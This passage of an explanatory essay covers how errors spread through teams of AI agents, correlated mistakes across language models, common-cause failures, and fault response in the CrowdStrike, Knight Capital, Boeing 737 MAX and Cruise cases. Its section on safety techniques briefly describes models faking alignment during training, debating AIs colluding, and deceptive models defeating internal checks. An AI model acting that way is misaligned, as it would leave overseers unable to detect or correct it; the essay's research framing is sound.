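A more direct way to study how errors spread is to make one agent faulty on purpose, without warning the others. Huang, Zhou and colleagues did this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), which tested six existing systems using the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In some runs, they rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would make hidden mistakes. In others, they intercepted its messages and replaced about a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

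Adding errors reduced performance by 23.7% on average in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat systems, where all the agents exchange messages with each other. The drop was only 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent oversees others. The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of adding errors.

The hierarchical systems may have done better because more than one agent worked on the same question, rather than because of the hierarchy itself. In one of them, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, and a judge made the final decision. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code and no other agent wrote a second version. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to the higher-level agent seeing several answers. They also tested one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones only on code,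 which may have made these structures look worse. Of the four kinds of task, code suffered most from errors, with performance falling by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% on translation, where a slightly wrong word often does little harm.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) separates the structure of a team from the behaviour of its agents in a model much like those for infectious diseases. A false claim at first spreads through a team if

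β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the rate at which agents adopt the claim over each connection, and δ is the rate at which they drop it. The number ρ(A) depends only on who is connected to whom, and rises as the team becomes more densely connected. Dividing the left side by δ gives a quantity that works much like the spread factor λ, with the claim spreading when that quantity is above 1.

Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. In a team of six agents that all message each other, ρ(A) is 5, so βρ(A) is 0.5, which is above δ, and the claim spreads. If five of the agents message only the sixth, ρ(A) is about 2.2, so βρ(A) is about 0.22, which is below δ, and the claim dies out.

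*From Spark to Fire*, however, reports experiments in which false claims quickly reached nearly every agent in teams with a central agent, but spread more slowly in decentralised teams. If connections alone don't explain this, agents probably adopted claims from the central agent more readily than claims from their peers. These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, whose centralised teams amplified errors the least. But their coordinator checked the work before combining it, while a coordinator that accepts a false claim can pass it to everyone. Any organisation with a central office faces the same trade-off, because the office can either catch errors or spread them. AI matters here mainly through its effect on β (how readily a model accepts a false claim) and δ (how often it later corrects itself).

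### Where the errors begin

The largest catalogue of failures in teams of AI agents is Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks. It sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Roughly a third of the failures involve misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask when something is unclear.

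Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, since even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites this as a reason to improve the system instead of the individual agent. The comparison with human organisations is sensible, but a catalogue of failures can't test it. A test would need to put a better model into the same structure and count the remaining failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also compares agents with human teams, and argues that the same failures can be more common among agents because language models process information differently from people.

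The catalogue also omits some failures among agents that belong to different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies these failures, which arise only when each agent serves a different party and keeps information private.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs from the first error to the visible failure. The error typically passed through five recorded steps. Often, one agent recorded a false belief about the task and sent it to another agent, and then an agent acted on it. Agents tended to carry misread observations further than invented facts before anything looked wrong.

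The two main systems in that study failed in different ways. In 90% of Magentic-One's failed runs, the agents had evidence against the error but did not use it, which suggests that the failures came more from the agents than from the system's structure. In CaptainAgent, 20% of the failures began when the manager gave the group the wrong task, and even a perfect team would have had trouble recovering from that. The 95 runs can't be used to estimate how often such errors lead to failure, because all of them failed and nobody knows how many similar errors the agents caught in successful runs.

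Other work also suggests that agents late in a chain are weak checks on earlier ones. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak of a team with one agent to plan, one to carry out the plan and one to review the work. A bad plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting chain whose later stages produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

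### Predicting how far an error will travel

If the spread of an error depends on both the agents and their connections, measuring both should help predict it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, using three Qwen models and six ways of organising a team. They ran each question twice, once with a planted error and once without it. Another language model scored how much the error changed what each agent received and what it sent on. They used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent responds to errors, then combined the estimates along the team's connections to predict the spread.

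Suppose three agents work in a chain and each passes on 60% of any change in its input. An error of size 1 planted in the first agent's input then shrinks to 0.6, 0.36 and finally about 0.22. If the first agent also sends its message directly to the third, the third receives 0.36 + 0.6 = 0.96 and passes on about 0.58. The extra connection more than doubles the final error, although the agents are the same. This is a version of the earlier sum 1 + λ + λ² + …, with a separate value for each connection.

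Yu and colleagues' predictions ranked the conditions well. Their correlation with the measured ranking averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the final effect directly. This is the clearest evidence so far that both the agents and the structure matter. But it comes mainly from question answering, and the scores measure how much the content changed rather than how likely the final answer was to be wrong.

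Using another language model to measure errors can lead to miscounts. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and researchers planted errors such as a wrong airport. An agent had to mention the wrong fact to point out a teammate's mistake, and the automatic judge counted this as a new error. Researchers using such a judge could mistake the correction of errors for their spread. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring the severity of errors separately from changes in content and by comparing their observers with stronger models.

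### When AI stops an error from spreading

Several of these experiments found that agents can also remove errors. In Kim and colleagues' results, teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are easier to check. Teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge what they received and added an inspector to correct messages. In the best case, this recovered 96.4% of the performance lost because of the faulty agent. Yu and colleagues used their predictions to choose which agent should receive extra documents, which raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and increased the amount of text the models processed by 16%.

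In all these cases, AI agents corrected errors that other AI agents had made or that researchers had planted. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve study, instead compares AI with people by repeating laboratory experiments on *herding*, or following other traders against one's own information. Each trader receives a private but unreliable hint about an asset's value, sees the price and the earlier trades, and then buys, sells or does nothing. In the simplest version, the price already reflects what the earlier trades revealed, so traders do best by following their own hints.

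In Hansen and Lee's experiments, language models herded, or followed other traders, less than the human traders in the original experiments. That could make a market more stable, because a mistaken purchase is less likely to set off a series of others. But the models could herd when Hansen and Lee told them to maximise profit and following others was profitable. How much an AI trader herds therefore depends partly on its instructions.

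Hansen and Lee's experiment compares AI with people, not with conventional trading programs. The program that sold 9% of trading volume in 2010 amplified the fall without following other traders' opinions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes herding by trading agents among the dangers of an electricity market run by AI, but it relies on a constructed scenario, not a real market. Hansen and Lee's experiment also gives each trader a separate hint, whereas thousands of investors who asked the same model about the same news could all sell at once without copying one another.

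## Failures that hit many copies and their backups at once

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several parts, copies or backups for one shared reason, as when investors all sell because they asked the same model about the same news. Common causes matter most for backups, because a backup is useful only if it works when the main part has failed. A second pump on the same circuit would not have kept the cellar from flooding, and in 2011 a single tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant.

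### The beta factor

Suppose a machine has two channels, such as two sensors that measure the same pressure, and stays safe as long as one of them works. Each channel fails with probability p. If the failures are independent, both channels fail with probability p², which is 1 in 10,000 when p is 0.01.

Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with the *beta factor*, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other channel. Each channel then has a probability βp of failing for a shared reason and (1 − β)p of failing for a reason of its own, so

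chance that both channels fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, or 11 times the figure for independent channels. Shared causes produce only a tenth of each channel's failures but over 90% of the double failures.

Adding a third channel with the same weakness lowers the chance of total failure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because a shared cause disables all three. Halving β instead would lower it to about 0.0006. Making each channel ten times as reliable would make double failures only about ten times rarer with β at 0.1, compared with a hundred times rarer if the channels were independent.

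The formula is crude, since it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. But it clearly shows what happens when both channels run the same conventional program on the same input. For faults in that program, β is 1 and the second channel gives no protection.

### Programs written by separate teams

An obvious remedy is to have several teams write the program separately, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. Engineers call this *N-version programming*. It works best if programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

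Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

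The students' programs could fail together more often than chance predicts even if no student copied another. Suppose each program fails on 1% of inputs, but all the failures fall within a difficult 2%, where each program independently has a 50% chance of failing. Two programs then fail together on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of inputs, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. An ambiguous specification can have the same effect, because several people may misread the same sentence.

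Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate claims about their work, which had examined only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. Voting among versions can still be useful when their failures aren't independent, but engineers can't multiply the versions' failure rates and trust the result.

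*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, points out that testing can't confirm that calculation for the most critical systems. If two programs fail together once in a billion hours, a tester would have to run them for about 114,000 years, on average, to see one joint failure. Even testing a thousand pairs at the same time would take more than a century.

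### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Most organisations don't commission several versions of a program. They run many copies of one. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to computers that ran its Falcon security software, and more than 8 million Windows systems began to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the following sequence:

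1. In February 2024, the company introduced a new type of detection rule. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.
2. The rules used in testing accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read it. The first rules sent to customers did the same and caused no trouble.
3. The July update contained a rule that required a particular value in field 21. An automatic checker approved it, because the checker also expected 21 inputs.
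4. On customers' computers, Falcon looked for a twenty-first value in a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The checker checked new rules against the definition with 21 fields, so it shared the fault it was supposed to catch and was not an independent safeguard against it.

CrowdStrike had also sent the rules to customers without a staged release. It now sends them to a small group first and waits for results before sending them to more customers. If the company had sent the July update to 1% of the affected computers and stopped there, about 80,000 would have crashed. Staging works even when the copies are identical because they don't all receive a faulty update at the same time.

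Identical copies can fail together without failing more often on average. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on a given day. If the crashes are independent, the company loses about one computer a day and a technician deals with it. If all the crashes have a single shared cause, the company loses none on most days and all 1,000 on one day about every three years. Both cases average one crash a day, but the shared cause raises the chance of a large harm in the earlier formula, because losing every computer at once forces the company to close.

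AI did not cause the CrowdStrike failure. Falcon does contain machine-learning models, but the company described the faulty rules as separate from them.

### Repeating the experiment with AI agents

The main obstacle to N-version programming used to be the expense of producing many versions of a program, but AI agents have made this cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to agents built on 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Each agent wrote one version of the program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an entry test and were then tested on a million random cases.

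More than half of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The excess was far greater among programs written in the same language. At least two of the Pascal programs failed together on 419 cases, when about three would be expected.

Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Part of the specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the first circle can be far larger than the second. Models from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

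Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs and found an average of 131 failures with voting, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. When two of the three programs had the same geometric mistake, the majority vote produced the wrong answer.

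A broader experiment had a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 competition problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain when all five programs came from one model. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. The programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem permits, where a backup is needed most.

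Both experiments suggest that replacing human programmers with models from several companies does not eliminate shared mistakes, but neither establishes that AI agents share more mistakes than people do. Nogueira and colleagues had no human group. Ron and colleagues used the same specification as Knight and Leveson, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the amount by which shared failures exceed what independence would predict depends on the number and quality of the programs.

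### Different models, the same wrong answers

The finished programs in those experiments were ordinary code. In an AI-powered system, the model itself makes decisions, and an organisation might use a second model as a backup or check. The second model would be most useful if it made different mistakes from the first.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different language models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, averaged across pairs, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with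 13% for random choice.

On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement between two models by only about 2 percentage points, while a pair of models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. On the second, sharing a company added about 7 points and higher accuracy added about 5. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. A buyer who used one as a backup for the other would have gained almost no protection.

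Some of the agreement reflects the questions more than the models. A wrong option can tempt people as well as models, and *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that models sometimes agreed on a "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. Kim, Garg and colleagues had no human answers to these questions for comparison.

A high rate of agreement also doesn't mean that joint failures are becoming more common. Two models that each err on 30% of questions, independently, are both wrong on 9%. Two better models that each err on 5%, but always on the same questions, are both wrong on 5%. In the beta-factor formula, the better pair has a higher β and a lower p. It fails together less often, but its second model is useless as a backup.

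Newer models still have this problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all 15 were wrong on the same questions about 3% of the time, in both an easier set and a harder one. This was far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the correlation between pairs, even when the pool contained only one model per provider. The estimate is based on only 16 questions in one set and 6 in the other, so a few bad questions could change it considerably. Still, it suggests that the correlation between pairs, which researchers usually report, is a poor guide to the chance that every backup fails.

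Majority voting corrects fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark study, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models made their errors independently and were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

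### How much a second opinion is worth

When several estimates are averaged, shared errors remain while separate errors partly cancel. If n equally good estimates have errors with correlation ρ between every pair, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ at 0, three estimates count as three. With ρ at 1, they count as one. As n grows, the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

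Two recent papers give correlations for numerical answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities, and found a correlation of 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between different models. The formula turns these into the following values:

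| Source of the estimates | Error correlation | Three estimates count as | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model, asked repeatedly | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Different small models | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Three companies' models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Human forecasters, at the middle of the cited range | 0.2 | 2.1 | 5 |

A different model therefore gives only a slightly better second opinion than the same model asked again. The gap between models and people is less certain than it looks in the table, because the human figure comes from earlier work on other questions. The correlation also rises for both people and models when an unlikely event happens, since every sensible forecaster is then wrong in the same direction.

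Judging shows the same effect as forecasting. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families judged other models' work. Together, their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will approve them. Suppose one model answers multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, a second model checks its answers, and each model errs on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, the checker approves about 3% of the first model's errors. If the checker instead errs on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option 60% of the time, it approves 30% of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues saw this pattern when they used models as judges. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

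Agreement can then be misleading, because people often find it reassuring when advisers agree and take disagreement as a warning. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) put medical questions to panels of three models and found that in many of the panels' high-risk errors, all three models gave the same wrong answer, so there would be no disagreement to prompt a doctor to look again.

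Choosing a checker from another company may not solve this. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model, from different developers, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The second stage helped most when its errors were least like those of the first, whatever family it came from. The experiment tested only six arrangements, but it suggests that buyers should measure how much two models' errors overlap on their task rather than assume that models from different developers make different errors.

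### One model behind many decisions

When many organisations rely on the same model, a person it misjudges can't get a second chance elsewhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated this with real résumés and job descriptions. Up to 20 simulated firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked people at random, an applicant would have had a 0.3% chance of being rejected by all 20. When the firms picked among different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all 20 used one model, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75%.

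Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuited to the job and rightly rejected everywhere. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured few had many offers to choose from and left the rest for others. Firms did best with the latest models, which were more alike in their errors but also more accurate. Diversity is therefore not always worth a loss of accuracy, at least when each mistake affects only one firm's hire. The case for diversity is stronger when a thousand simultaneous mistakes would do more than a thousand times the damage of one.

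### Safety techniques with shared weaknesses

AI developers often combine several techniques to keep a model's behaviour safe, so that one will work if another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked how far these techniques share weaknesses. They begin with ten imaginary techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail at once is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion, if the failures are independent, but it rises to 1 in 10 if the techniques always fail together, because nine of them then add no protection.

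Between these extremes, even a small fraction of shared failures accounts for most of the chance that all the techniques fail together. With β = 0.1, the beta-factor formula gives a chance of about 1 in 100 for ten techniques. With β = 0.01, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, which is still 10 million times the figure for independent techniques.

Dung and Mai then compared seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training methods:

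- People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the answers they prefer.
- Another AI model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one learns what the supervisor meant.

These three share almost all their weaknesses. For example, each depends on answers being easier to judge than to produce, so all three could fail together if a model's work becomes too difficult to judge. They could also all fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims.

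Other techniques have different weaknesses. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's deception, but the two might collude. *Representation engineering* changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. It does not depend on judging answers or on a second AI, but a model that became deceptive early might defeat it. Dung and Mai suggest combining the two, since together they cover nearly all of the listed conditions. Both could still fail if a model behaved well in training and differently in new situations, a weakness shared by six of the seven techniques.

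The comparison is based on argument rather than measured failures. Two techniques that share a weakness could fail together, but they may not usually do so, and nobody knows the value of β for any pair. Dung and Mai also left out tests and monitoring of finished models, which might catch what the training techniques missed. Their example still shows that a developer can't calculate the chance of ten safeguards all failing by multiplying their failure rates.

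### Whether AI makes common causes worse

Identical copies of an AI system are no more likely to fail together than identical copies of conventional software, and may be slightly less likely to. Copies of a conventional program that receive the same input fail together every time. A language model's answers usually involve some chance, so a vote among copies can remove random errors, as in Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle, but not errors the model makes consistently.

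The case for an AI-specific problem is stronger for models that look different from each other. An organisation that buys models from two suppliers may believe they are independent, even though both suppliers trained on much of the same text with similar methods. Knight and Leveson found a milder form of this problem in programs written separately by people, so the difference is probably one of degree. To measure that difference, researchers would need to give the same task to several AI models and several separately written conventional programs, then compare the values of β. None of the experiments described here did that.

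Breadth of use is another reason for concern. A fault in a payroll program disrupts payrolls, but a single language model may screen job applicants, write code and summarise medical notes, and a bad update could affect all of these on the same day. Some software has the same reach without AI, including operating systems and CrowdStrike's software, which organisations of every kind had installed. It is newer for one model to both do the work and check it, as when one copy writes a program and another reviews it. A blind spot in the model can then both cause an error and keep the reviewing copy from catching it.

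A simple conventional check may protect against a model's errors better than a second model would. If an AI agent issues refunds, a hand-written rule that blocks any refund above the price paid will miss many kinds of error. But the rule's faults have little to do with the text the model learned from, so it could add more protection than a far more capable checker that makes the same mistakes as the agent.

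## Whether a fault is noticed and stopped in time

A rule that blocks excessive refunds acts before any money leaves the account. When a fault gets past every such rule, someone has to notice it, work out what is wrong and stop it, and the damage may keep growing in the meantime. If the damage doubles every D minutes and the whole response takes T minutes, one error becomes

2^(T/D) errors

Suppose a fault in a warehouse doubles the number of misdirected parcels every 10 minutes. The staff need 10 minutes to notice, 15 to find the cause and 5 to stop the conveyor, so one wrong parcel becomes eight. An alarm that alerted them instantly would halve that to four. If the number doubled every 5 minutes, the same 30-minute response would leave 64 wrong parcels. The growth depends only on the ratio of response time to doubling time, so a system that spreads faults twice as fast is no worse if people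 or machines also respond twice as fast.

### Visible and silent failures

A conventional program that tries to divide by zero usually stops and reports the line of code that failed. A language model that doesn't know a shop's refund policy may instead describe one that doesn't exist, in the same format and tone as a correct answer. If staff read a random 1% of its conversations, customers will receive about 100 wrong answers, on average, before staff read one. If staff recognise only half of the wrong answers they read, customers will receive about 200, on average, before staff recognise one.

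A crash also stops the program from sending bad output to others. This helps only if the system can do without the program for a while. The fault in CrowdStrike's update was obvious within minutes, but the update still did enormous harm.

The cause of a fault is usually easier to find in conventional software than in a trained model. Engineers can rerun a conventional program with the same input and follow it line by line. A trained model has no single line that contains the mistake, and a second run may give a different answer. Timing bugs in conventional software are an exception. The race conditions behind the 2003 blackout and the Amazon failure were hard to reproduce.

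Stopping a fault is much the same for AI as for other automation, because engineers can disconnect a model or restore an earlier version as they would with any program. They can't always undo what people or other programs have already done with its output.

Conventional software can also be wrong without any warning. The Patriot battery's clock drifted for 100 hours without an error message, and in 2003 FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarms had stopped. But people can often check a conventional program's output quickly and exactly, such as by comparing the number of shares bought with the number ordered. The main disadvantage of AI here is that people use it for work that takes a lot of effort to check. A summary of a patient's medical notes, for example, has no such total to compare, so the only way to check it may be to read the notes.

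Thapa and colleagues argue that operators of critical infrastructure should measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment. This time includes checking the alert, getting a decision approved and confirming that the action worked. A detector that reacts in a second but gives many false alarms may not shorten it.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in conventional software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the following sequence:

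1. In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
2. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved the counting elsewhere in 2005 and did not retest the old function.
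3. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
4. The market opened at 9:30 a.m. Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded.
5. Engineers looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

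In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. The loss works out at roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had the information it needed to catch the fault. Another part of its system had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the servers sending them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring tool did not display the limit, and its figures became late and inaccurate during heavy trading.

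Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second, so an automatic stop at that limit would have triggered before anyone could have read an email. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would also have exposed the fault.

The failed repair shows why understanding a fault matters as much as noticing it. The engineers removed the latest change, which is often a sensible first response to a new fault, but this spread the fault from one server to eight because the problem was in the old code. They also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

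Knight had received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but, according to the SEC, did not consider whether its systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The software involved, MCAS, was conventional. It moved the tailplane to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pointing too steeply into the airflow. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

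On Lion Air Flight 610, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, the flight-control software that relied on that sensor, pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again with a switch on the control column. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS could act again. This cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual for flight crews. The bad sensor also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude readings disagree, so the pilots faced several apparent problems at once. An alert should have appeared when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display.

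Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise unwanted movement of the tailplane within seconds and switch off its motor, as a standard procedure required. US accident investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other warnings that a failed sensor would cause. The assumption had some basis, because a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the day before the accident. That crew, who happened to have a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor and landed safely.

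Pilots knew about MCAS by the time of the second crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew switched off the motor that moves the tailplane, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn it back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had probably understood the fault, but too late for the standard remedy to work.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack appears too high, and neither change requires a pilot to diagnose a fault quickly.

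### The Cruise robotaxi, October 2023

Trained models play a larger part in the third case. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her for about 6 metres while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) released a redacted technical report that it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent, with these times:

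| Seconds after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
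| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Just before the impact, the sensors that the car used to locate a collision could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to this side collision was to pull over into the outermost lane. Although the car was already in that lane, its map had the lane's edge wrongly labelled, so the car drove on to find an acceptable place to stop. If either the recorded location or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

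The car classified the accident as a "side collision", which was plausible but wrong. The system accepted this as a valid result, and nothing in the car flagged it as doubtful. The car then pulled over, as designed. Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible precaution because a stationary car in traffic is a hazard, but here it caused further injury. Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the usual sense that contributed to the accident.

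*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the Cruise car had been tracking the pedestrian and had camera images of the first collision, but then in effect lost track of her. Her legs stayed visible to one camera throughout. Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote operator's approval before moving again. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over.

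A check on wheel speeds, much cruder than the car's perception system, finally stopped the car. It detected that the wheels were not turning as they should, but did not identify a person. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Koopman and Exponent disagree more about the first impact than about the dragging. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman replies that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, which follows from Exponent's own calculation. On the dragging, however, Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would have known something had happened and would have investigated before driving on.

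Cruise also had trouble passing on what it knew. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed regulators that day. The staff at those briefings did not mention the dragging and relied on a video to show it, but connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing the video properly. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars.

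### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are often poor at stopping faults in automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a case, so the operator gets the hardest cases.

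People are poorly suited to both tasks. Few can concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. To take over well, an operator needs practised skills and an up-to-date picture of the process, which people normally get by doing the work themselves. Bainbridge thought that some automated plants were relying on operators who had learnt their skills before automation, and that later generations might not have those skills. Also, if a computer makes decisions better or faster than a person can, the person can't check in real time whether those decisions are right.

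The operators of a hypothetical plant handle 990 routine problems and 10 difficult ones each year. They get 1% of the routine problems and 10% of the difficult ones wrong, or about 11 failures. An automatic system takes over the routine problems and handles them perfectly. With less practice, the operators now get 30% of the difficult problems wrong. Total failures fall from about 11 to 3, but failures on difficult problems rise from 1 to 3. If only the difficult problems can grow into large harms, the plant has become more dangerous even though it has fewer failures overall.

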